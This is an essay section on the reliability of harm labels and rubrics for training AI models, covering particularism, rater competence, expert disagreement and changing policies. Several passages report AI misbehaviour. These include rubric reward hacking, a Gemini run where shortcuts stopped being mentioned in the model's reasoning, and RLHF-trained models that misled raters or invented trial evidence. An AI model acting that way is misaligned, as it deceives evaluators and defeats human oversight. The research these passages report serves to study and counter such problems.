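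W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held a moderate version of this view. He listed several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring people. Each one always counts for or against an action, but another duty may outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains that Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what we should do, all things considered. If Ross is right, a developer can list the relevant features and say which way each one counts, but adding them up with fixed weights will not always give the right verdict.

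Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that a feature must always count the same way. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. Similarly, suppose an assistant's reply says how much of a common painkiller is life-threatening. This counts against the reply if the user has just talked about wanting to die, but in its favour if the user is a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets. If the feature "states a dangerous dose" had a fixed negative weight, it would penalise the reply in both cases.

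Dancy's position is called particularism. Its strongest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is the view that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version allows that some principles may be true but holds that good moral judgement doesn't depend on them.

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argues that however carefully someone writes down what a good person would do, following the text mechanically will sometimes give a result that a good person can see is wrong. Part of the difficulty is that words such as "cruel" and "brave" describe and evaluate at the same time. Bernard Williams called these *thick* concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). In *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Väyrynen (2016) contrasts them with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which contain little or no description.

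Thick concepts cast doubt on the premise that people can check features without first judging the response. "Cruel", like "judgmental", carries an evaluation, even though "Is the reply cruel?" sounds more factual than "Is the reply wrong?" and raters may well agree on the answer. More neutral wording tends to cover different replies. McDowell's more general "disentangling" argument, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, is that a person who did not share or at least understand the evaluative outlook behind "cruel" could not tell which new cases it applies to. If so, there may be no neutral description that picks out all and only the cruel replies.

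Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, have good replies. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) argues that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. In the painkiller case, stating the dose matters only because it changes the risk of a death. It counts against the reply to the suicidal user because it raises that risk, and in favour of the reply to the parent because it lowers it, so the underlying reason is the same in both cases. Crisp also thinks it is hard to deny that causing suffering to an animal always counts against an action, even if something else can outweigh it.

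Another reply is that a principle can include its own exceptions. "Return what you borrow unless the lender had no right to it" covers the case of the stolen book. The effect of borrowing depends on context, but a one-sentence rule describes how. The particularist has to show that such exceptions never end, and a few examples can't show that. The long history of failed attempts to codify morality is some evidence for the particularist's view, but philosophers may have failed because they disagreed about values or because the correct code is long.

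People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in much the same way as each other. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people could hardly do this unless the cases had something in common. A particularist can answer that there is a pattern, but that only people who share the moral outlook can see it and that it can't be stated in neutral terms.

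Even if generalists are right that some features always count the same way, that may not help developers much. Crisp's reply replaces "states a dangerous dose", which anyone can check by reading, with "makes a death more likely", which is a prediction about a stranger. The features that always count the same way tend to be effects on people, and these are the hardest for a labeller to establish. Similarly, if people's verdicts follow a real pattern that nobody can write down, a model might learn it from verdict labels. The labellers' judgement, not a list of features, would then justify those labels.

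A feature list, like a written rubric, can show that a reply breaks a policy, such as one against stating dangerous doses. Whether the reply is harmful depends on whether the policy gives the right answer in that case.

### What training does to a feature

Training changes the responses being checked, because the model learns to produce whatever features raise its score. A feature that used to appear in good answers can then appear in bad ones too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

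Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways this happens. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A grader decided which criteria an answer met. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate. In others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then judged the same answers against the same rubrics, but did not influence training.

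First, the model can exploit the grader's mistakes. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits.

With the weak grader, the share of new credits given for things the judges found missing from the answers rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science. The true rates may be higher, since a credit counted as correct if even one judge approved it.

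Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only some parts of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted statements on roughly the right topic. A criterion such as "directs the user to help they can reach from Portugal" could lead to any of these mistakes. A grader might give the points to a reply that said "help is always available, wherever you are".

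Second, the model can exploit the rubric even when the grader applies it well. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) than the original's but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less factually correct (−0.85).

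This is the same gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found, and it raises the same question of whether the overall verdict deserves more trust than the features. The answers contained more false claims as training went on, which is a serious fault in medical advice, so there was good reason to mark them down besides their length. A dislike of long answers alone would not have made the verdict trustworthy. The study's main weakness is that models did all the judging. They agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that doesn't validate their overall preferences.

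One possible explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. These criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried less than 9%. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to 42.5%, while the share it satisfied for correctness and omissions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they ran each configuration only once. The pattern is worrying for harm labels in particular, because norms against harm are mostly about what a response should leave out.

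Adding up points also lets a response miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. The rubric given earlier for the Lisbon user, who wants to hurt themselves, has this weakness. Consider a reply that directs the user to Portuguese emergency services, is sympathetic and offers to find a local crisis line, but also describes methods of self-harm. It scores 6 of the 9 points, one more than the reply with the useless American number. The rubric's author surely did not intend the three good features to make up for describing methods. One remedy is to group criteria so that a response gets no credit unless it meets all of them.

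Another defence, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step of training, so that the model never trains twice on quite the same rubric. This fits the account in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), which describes reward hacking as overfitting to one version of a rubric. But dropping criteria can't add a missing one, so if the full rubric doesn't penalise false claims, no selection from it will. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

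### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a warning sign faded while the behaviour behind it persisted. The company analysed this run, which was separate from its production models, to estimate the effect of letting training act on a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly.

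According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted words in the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement of 61%, even though the model was cheating more often.

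Training pressure on the reasoning was probably responsible. In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Such mentions are a useful warning sign only when training doesn't reward leaving them out.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so cheating does not have to increase as models improve. The Google case shows why it matters whether such a finding comes from inspecting the models' work or from reading their account of it.

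### Named scores inside a reward model

Some reward models appear to provide both features and a verdict. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes one called ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 named scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Another part of the model combines these scores into one number, using weights that depend on the prompt. A developer who doubts a low total can check which of the 19 scores caused it.

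That explanation is reliable only to the extent that each score measures what it is named after. A model learns to produce a "correctness" score from examples that people rated for correctness, but the correct answers in those examples may also have been longer or more confident in tone, so the score could be measuring length or confidence instead. To check, an auditor needs pairs of responses that differ only in correctness. The correctness score should change between them, and the other scores mostly should not. The auditor also needs pairs with the same content in different words, for which the correctness score should stay the same.

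*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested many reward models' overall preferences using changes of this second kind, among others. When the wording or structure of a response changed but its meaning did not, the models often became significantly less confident in the better response. In the ordinary chat part of the test, ArmoRM had significant problems with two of the ten kinds of change. The researchers suspect that such models rely more on surface wording than on meaning.

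Testing the total score can't show which component score is wrong, and a model can pass even if some component scores have misleading names. Suppose "helpfulness" and "correctness" rise and fall together because both mostly track length. The total may still rank typical responses well, since longer answers are often better. But a developer who increased the weight on correctness to discourage false claims would get longer answers. Before citing a low correctness score as the reason for a label, the developer needs evidence that this score responds to errors.

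## When raters are not competent to judge

Only people who can recognise errors can show that a score responds to them, and for many harm labels the raters can't recognise the errors. Suppose a user who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks what to take for a sore knee, and the assistant recommends ibuprofen in a friendly, well-organised answer. Ibuprofen can raise the amount of lithium in the blood to a toxic level. Raters who don't know this will agree that the answer is safe, however many of them are asked.

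### Four ways to be unable to judge

| What goes wrong | Example | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| The rater lacks the facts | Approves ibuprofen for someone on lithium | The rater changes the label after looking up the drug |
| The rater lacks the context | Sees nothing wrong when a chatbot cheerfully sends a user off to find "the lynching tree" | Raters from the group concerned lean one way and the others lean the other way |
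| The rater lacks moral judgement | Knows that a husband wants to read his wife's messages secretly, and gives her wishes no weight | The label changes when the spouses swap roles, or when the same cases come in a different order |
| The response misleads the rater | Accepts a false claim because the answer backs it with an invented quotation | Approval rises during training but accuracy doesn't |

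Raters can agree closely in all four cases. Raters with similar schooling lack the same facts, neighbours often share a prejudice, and an answer that persuades one reader tends to persuade others. Checking for each sign in the table therefore requires more than a count of labels, such as a reference work, raters from elsewhere or items with known answers.

The failures also need different remedies. A pharmacist can supply the missing fact about lithium, but may know no more than anyone else about what a phrase means to the people it targets. Neither kind of knowledge will help a rater who understands the wife's position but doesn't care about it.

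### Where a crowd and the experts parted

The lynching example comes from DICES, the set of conversations that also contains the flat-Earth exchange. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of labels for all 350 conversations. One came from 104 raters of varied age and ethnicity, after the researchers excluded 19 others whose answers looked careless. The other came from trust-and-safety experts, who typically write a company's rating guidelines and oversee its safety tests.

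| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Most raters: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts' labels and the crowd's majority labels differ on 34% of the conversations. If the experts were always right, the crowd's majority missed 60% of the unsafe conversations. If the majority was always right, the experts wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe ones.

Much of the gap concerned bias. The experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, about twice as often as the crowd (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias about gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%). When one user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", the chatbot replied that it wasn't the best person to ask and wondered why the user wanted to know. The experts called this unsafe, but 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. The crowd objected more often to harmful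 advice and to the chatbot tolerating abuse from the user. On sexist conversations, the raters were fairly consistent with one another but agreed with the experts hardly more than by chance, so random error can't explain why the two groups differed.

Wang and colleagues argue that the experts know the company's policies, while the raters know from their own lives what hurts people, so they treat neither group as simply right. Their argument fits a chat about the Fourth of July, which the experts flagged because the user mentioned fireworks, a regulated product. Fireworks laws vary between US states, and a rater who saw only a cheerful conversation wasn't overlooking an obvious danger. The two groups also used the labels for breaches of company policy about equally often but on different conversations, as we would expect if the raters were guessing at rules that the experts knew.

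In some other cases, raters lack relevant knowledge rather than having different expertise. When a user proposed looking for the lynching tree and the chatbot answered "Great!", 71% of Black raters called the reply unsafe, but only 44% of White raters did. The experts also called it unsafe. A rater who misses the reference to racist murder has no competing knowledge to offer. The experts' authority is also limited, because the dataset has no information on who they were or what they knew beyond the policies.

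### When the people affected disagree

People who live with a harm may know it best and still disagree about it. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) and their colleagues at Microsoft created *DisaBench*, a test of how AI models treat disabled people. To build it, they held workshops with more than 100 disabled people and drew up 12 categories of harm. Some harms are physical, as when a model tells a blind user to check an egg by touching the hot pan. Others are subtle, such as pity or "erasure", which means ignoring a disability where it matters.

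Four annotators with experience of disability rated how harmful 175 prompts were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. Two people then judged each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, and their average kappa was only 0.31. At least one of the two called 210 responses harmful, but both agreed on only 67 of these. Agreement was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18).

The drop from 0.63 to 0.31 doesn't show that responses are harder to judge than prompts. The prompts ranged from innocent to hostile and were rated on a five-point scale, whereas most responses were safe, which tends to lower kappa. The figures for pity and erasure also come from only about 30 responses each. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figures to real disagreement among disabled people, because the same guidelines produced good agreement about physical harm. That is plausible, but the guidelines may also have been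 clearer about physical harm than about pity.

A fifth rater, who had experience testing AI systems but no experience of disability, settled the 143 disputed responses, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. According to Kim and colleagues, this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own disability matched the category. They conclude that people with lived experience notice harms that standard safety evaluation misses. One adjudicator is weak evidence, and all three authors were annotators, so the standard by which the fifth rater missed harms came partly from the people who designed the test. But if the conclusion is right, it counts against the dataset's procedure, which gave the final decision on every disputed response to the person least equipped to notice subtle harms. Two widely used automated classifiers did far worse, flagging only 1% and 2% of the responses that the annotators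 had labelled harmful.

### How far specialists agree

Specialists also disagree, even in medicine. In HealthBench, a test of medical answers, physicians decide whether a response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians and found disagreement on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all decisions were "met", physicians guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of roughly 0.36.

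Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest came from how particular physicians judged particular cases, or from inconsistency. Where a question left out information or was ambiguous, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases. Where the question was clear but medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree that a medical question is open, but they seem to disagree more when they have to imagine missing details. For example, one doctor might picture a healthy adult with a sore knee while another wonders what other medication the patient takes.

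A developer can therefore ask for more information about the case before asking for more doctors. The gain may be modest, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody knows how much of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, since none of them judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

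Psychiatrists did even worse in a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then scored 360 AI responses on eight qualities. Reliability, measured by intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the responses), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists' scores also spread more widely on responses about suicidal thoughts than on responses about attention disorders.

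The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response acknowledged what an AI can't do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 out of 5, because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging the two scores gives a 3, which doesn't reflect anyone's clinical judgement.

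The paper also argues that such disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve it. But better measurement would resolve part of the disagreement about boundaries. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, because both features can be checked. They would still disagree about which of these a safe response needs. The evidence that the strictest psychiatrist had a single coherent outlook is also weak. The paper first describes 5 as the best score on every quality, but later treats that psychiatrist's high scores for harm as signs of more harm. If 5 was the best score, that psychiatrist was the strictest of the three on boundaries but the most lenient on harm.

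### Answers that mislead the rater

Raters may also misjudge answers because training has made the answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using scores from a reward model that imitated human evaluations. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with the story in front of them. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after it. With a more general reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and on a programming task it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The answers became hardly any more accurate. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

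A 2026 post on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, identified a serious flaw in the experiment. The reward model saw the question and the argument but never the story. The model in training saw only a short piece of the story, which didn't contain the answer for 86% to 88% of the questions. When the critics switched to a newer model and gave both models the whole story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the sign of reward hacking disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

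The critics are right that we can learn little from the experiment about ordinary training, in which the reward model usually has the material it needs. The experiment is much closer to training on labels from raters who can't check the answers. Its reward model could reward only how convincing an argument sounded, and the trained model became more convincing to people as well. A developer recreates those conditions by asking raters who don't know chemistry to choose between two answers about chemistry, especially if the model doesn't know the answer either. The critics' own result is more hopeful, since a model that could earn its reward by being right largely did so.

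More recent work finds the same pressure when persuasion itself is the goal. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a small model act as prosecutor in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and rewarded it for how far it moved a juror, played by another language model, towards conviction. After 100 steps of training against a sceptical juror, it invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. Both invented evidence and honest logical argument went with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Later versions of the model were also worse at recognising their own inventions, so asking the model would have been a poor safeguard.

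People can also be persuaded. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to sway people who were taking a quiz for a reward. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for right answers, which raised people's scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them.

### Whether there are moral experts

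A rater who knows the drug, understands the phrase and has checked every quotation can still judge badly. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls described the "competent judges" whose moral judgements deserve confidence. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, be willing to reconsider and try to allow for their own biases. They must also understand the interests at stake, from experience or by imagining them as their own.

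Even a competent judge can decide badly out of fear or self-interest, so Rawls relied only on "considered" judgements. These concern a real conflict of interests and follow a careful inquiry in which everyone involved can speak. The judge feels sure of the verdict and has nothing to gain or lose by it. Other competent judges, at other times, decide similar cases the same way. The judge also must not reach the verdict by consciously applying a moral principle, because Rawls wanted to use these verdicts to find and test principles.

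Few harm labels would meet Rawls's conditions. Raters mostly judge invented requests, in minutes, without hearing from anyone concerned. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries aren't stable, since competent people decided the same cases differently. Labels from raters who applied a rubric fail the last condition by design, so a developer can't cite them as evidence that the rubric is morally right. Rawls's conditions still give some idea of what a developer would have to show before claiming that its labels capture sound moral judgement, though he didn't propose them as a standard for training data and a label can be useful without meeting them.

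Rawls defined competent judges by their qualities, not their verdicts. If we chose judges because they condemn reading a wife's messages, their condemnation would be no evidence that it is wrong. Hume faced the same difficulty with his true critics of art and asked, "But where are such critics to be found?" (Hume Texts Online). He answered that whether someone has good sense, practice and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate and argue about like any other. He added that many people who would never notice a fine stroke on their own can appreciate it once someone points it out.

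This avoids the circle, but it doesn't show that open-mindedness or practice makes people better moral judges. We know that training makes better doctors because we can see whether patients recover. To test moral judges in the same way, we would need cases in which everyone already knows the right answer, and those cases don't call for an expert. In Hume's story, the wine tasters were vindicated when a key was found at the bottom of the cask. Hume insists that they would have been just as discerning if nobody had emptied it, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Moral experts always face that difficulty, which the philosopher Michael Cholbi called the "credentials problem" in 2007.

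Philosophers are the obvious candidates for more competent raters. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that they have advantages because they have practice in argument, understand moral concepts and have time to think. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested one consequence of this view in studies from 2012 and 2015. They gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas, such as whether to save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a man in front of it. The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. The effect persisted among philosophers who knew such problems well and when the researchers asked them to reflect.

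The order of the cases doesn't affect whether it is right to push the man, so the result counts against Singer's claim. It counts less against Rawls, who excluded hypothetical cases and preferred ones that aren't especially difficult. Harm labels can't be defended in the same way, because much of the data consists of hypothetical requests and the disputed cases are difficult. The studies don't show that philosophers have nothing to offer. Someone whose verdicts are inconsistent can still be good at noticing considerations that others miss, and *MoReBench* asked its philosophers to write down such considerations.

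Another way to find moral experts is to ask people whose advice they trust. Danica Dillion and colleagues did something similar in 2025 when they asked Americans to compare GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The model's advice may well have been good, but its developer had trained it partly on people's approval, so we would expect people to approve of its advice whether or not it was better. Their ratings are therefore especially weak evidence of moral expertise.

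Some people are probably better than others at moral judgement, in the sense that they notice more and are less easily swayed by what doesn't matter. The lack of this ability is easier to detect than its presence. A developer can check whether a rater gets the facts of a case wrong, can't describe what the wife stands to lose, or changes a verdict when the order of presentation changes. None of these tests assumes an answer to the moral question. People who pass them all may still disagree. Hume thought that some differences of taste, due to temperament or to the customs of an age and country, are blameless on both sides and can't be settled by any standard. If moral differences are sometimes like that, finding better judges won't settle the label, and the developer needs a fair way to decide.

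### What a developer can do about it

When raters lack the facts, the natural remedy is to use specialists, meaning anyone who has the missing knowledge. That is a pharmacist for questions about lithium, and probably a blind person for the tone of advice to a blind user. Specialists are expensive, so developers often want a model to grade instead. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, two groups of physicians and GPT-5.1 applied the same rubrics. GPT-5.1's F1 score, averaged over the two verdicts, was 0.78 against one group and 0.74 against the other. The physicians' agreement with each other was substantial but uneven, so which group a developer hires affects how good its grader appears to be.

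A model can also assist a rater instead of replacing one. It could look up ibuprofen and show the rater the warning about lithium, so that the rater only has to read a passage from a reliable source. But the rater may trust an assistant that is confident and wrong. Debate is meant to reduce this risk by having two models argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In earlier work that *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites, debate helped non-experts reach up to 88% accuracy on hard reading questions. The 2025 paper itself tests debate on judges who already hold beliefs about a disputed subject, which is closer to the situation of most raters. Debate works best when the judge can verify something, such as a quotation. It helps less with whether a wife's privacy outweighs her husband's worry, because no passage can settle that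 question.

Dividing the question into parts can also help. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced a grader's overall scores for health advice with a tree of yes-or-no questions, and the grader's agreement with six health experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. A rater with no medical training can say whether the user takes lithium and whether the reply recommends ibuprofen, but someone who knows that the two drugs interact has to think of asking both questions first.

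The most direct way to check a prediction of harm is to wait and see what happens. In *RLHS* (2025), raters give feedback after seeing some of what followed from an answer. The paper proves that the error in estimating which of two models serves people better shrinks exponentially as raters see more steps of the aftermath, provided that later effects count for less. For example, if each step counts 90% as much as the one before, everything after the twentieth step makes up only 12% of the total (0.9²⁰). This suits cases where the harm appears quickly, as when a shopper discovers the next day that a camera lacks the promised feature, but it works less well for a slow poisoning. Nobody should test instructions for a bomb by waiting to see whether they work. A developer can have a model simulate the aftermath instead, but the simulator then needs the facts that the raters lacked. If it leaves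 out the rise in lithium, for example, raters will see only that the user's knee got better.

The cheapest remedy is to let raters answer "cannot judge" and to send those cases to someone who can. Raters may not use it enough. The crowd in Wang and colleagues' comparison chose "unsure" only 6.2% of the time, although its majority differed from the experts on a third of the conversations. Payment can make this worse. Suppose a rater earns r for a right answer, w for a wrong one and a for abstaining. A rater who is right with probability p earns more by answering whenever

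p > (a − w) / (r − w).

On the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a right answer given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one and $2 for "unsure". Raters could therefore expect to earn more by answering than by abstaining if their chance of being right was above 1/8, and a rater who guessed at random and claimed to be certain earned $5 on average. They discouraged "unsure" on purpose because they wanted decisions. A developer who wants raters to abstain unless they are at least 80% sure would have to pay $7.40 for abstaining, and would need items with known answers to determine whether to pay $9 or $1 for the other responses.

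Even with the right incentives, raters will use the option only when they notice their own ignorance. A rater who has never heard that painkillers can interact with lithium, or who believes a false argument, won't feel unsure.

### Who needs the knowledge when there is a rubric

A rubric or a list of features lets raters rely on its author for much of the expertise they would otherwise need. A pharmacist can write "does not recommend ibuprofen or similar painkillers to someone who takes lithium" once, and thousands of raters can apply it without studying pharmacology. But they still have to recognise when it applies. The user may write "my mood tablets" or give a brand name, and the reply may recommend a brand of ibuprofen without using the word. A rater who doesn't make the connection will wrongly decide that the rule doesn't apply.

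*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents about mental health, has clinicians record whether each criterion applies to a conversation before they record whether the chatbot met it, partly met it or missed it. Graders must cite the messages that show the criterion applies. A reviewer can then see whether a wrong label came from misreading the situation or from misjudging the reply. The clinicians still found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety, even after practising together.

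Ignorance is harder to detect in a rubric's author than in a rater. If the doctor who wrote the rubric forgot that ibuprofen interacts with lithium, raters can apply every criterion correctly and still pass a reply that recommends ibuprofen to someone taking lithium. Agreement will be high, each feature label will be accurate, and no rater will have a reason to choose "cannot judge".

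## When norms, policies or facts change

A rubric can turn out to be wrong when new evidence appears, even if its author overlooked nothing. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts away from babies at high risk of allergy until the age of three. Raters applying that advice would have labelled a reply recommending peanut products for such a baby as harmful, and most doctors would have agreed. In 2015 researchers in London reported that high-risk babies who ate peanut products regularly were about 80% less likely to be allergic to peanuts at five, so the label was wrong even though it had both a rubric and agreement behind it.

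### Which changes a label should follow

Four different things can put a label out of date, and whether the label should change depends on what it claims.

| What changes | Example | Labels that should change |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | More people take offence at a joke than five years ago | Reports of what people think |
| The developer's policy or the law | A company stops treating a bare refusal as the best reply | Findings that a response breaks that policy or law |
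| The facts about harm | A crisis line changes its number, or a trial overturns medical advice | Judgements of harm |
| The moral verdict | People conclude that an old judgement was always mistaken | Judgements of moral acceptability |

The facts behind a label can change, or people can learn that they had them wrong. If a crisis line closes in 2026, a reply that gave its number in 2024 was still good when it was written, so a developer should keep the old label and add a new one. The advice about peanuts was already bad in 2000, though nobody knew it, so the developer should withdraw the old label.

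Public opinion and moral verdicts are easy to confuse because they often change together. In 2001, 40% of US adults told the polling firm Gallup that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable. The figure reached 71% in 2022 and fell to 64% in 2023. People who changed their minds in those years mostly concluded that they had been wrong before, not that such relationships had become acceptable around 2010. A moral label should follow that conclusion if the reasons for it are good, but a poll doesn't supply those reasons. A label that followed the poll would imply that gay relationships became a little less acceptable between 2022 and 2023, which hardly anyone on either side believes.

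Someone who thinks a mandate from voters justifies labels has more reason to change them to match the poll, since voters are entitled to change their minds. But the label then records a decision about what an assistant may say, and it should be worded as one.

### How judgements drift

Majority labels can change a lot over time. Based on Gallup's figures, most of a random group of five US adults would have chosen "acceptable" 32% of the time in 2001, 85% in 2022 and 75% in 2023.

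Raters' judgments can also drift without any change in their values. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people judged whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, as assistants improve and give fewer dangerous replies, raters may start calling milder ones harmful. Labels would then become stricter from year to year without anyone deciding that they should.

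A developer who wants to detect drift has to give comparable raters the same items and instructions at different times. One item is rarely enough. If 60 of 100 raters called a reply safe in 2024 and 52 of 100 new raters did in 2026, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if raters' views had not changed.

A model's score can also change when the standard changes, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that newer models comply better with the company's published rules, but attributes a small part of the improvement to measuring older models against more recent policies.

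### What it costs to change a label

OpenAI said it developed Rule-Based Rewards, its method of scoring replies by their features, partly because its safety policies can change. If they do, the human feedback it has already collected "might become outdated", and OpenAI then needs new data.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of replies to users who mention self-harm. The old policy favoured replies without crisis resources, and the new one favours replies that include them.

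| Ground | New judgements needed | What the developer rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with five votes per pair | 50,000 votes | The reward model, then the assistant |
| Rubric applied by a grader | One edit, 10,000 gradings and a human check of a sample | The reward model, if there is one, then the assistant |
| Features, if "gives crisis resources" is already on record | None | The ranking rules and weights, then the assistant |
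| Features, if the policy now requires a line that works in the user's country | 20,000 checks, one for each reply | The ranking rules and weights, then the assistant |

Checkable features take by far the least work to update if the developer happened to record the right one. Otherwise someone has to go back to the replies, and in the last row each check requires looking up a phone number.

In every row, the last step is to retrain the assistant. OpenAI describes its rules as quick to update "without the need for extensive retraining". This is true of the scoring, but an assistant trained on the old scores will behave as before until it goes through another round of reinforcement learning.

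A developer who adds new labels after a policy change has to delete the old ones, give them less weight or outnumber them. Suppose 800 old labels favour replies without resources and 200 new ones, on similar pairs, favour replies with them. A reward model fitted to all 1,000 will score the reply without resources higher by ln(800/200), or about 1.4, so training will keep rewarding replies that follow the old policy.

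AI graders make labels easier to update, but OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a biased grader's mistakes. Collecting 50,000 votes from human raters is slow, but some of them might point out that the new policy is a bad one.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Many developers run a classifier alongside the assistant to catch unsafe requests and replies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people labelled under a safety policy, without access to the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy changes, the developer must collect new examples and retrain the classifier.

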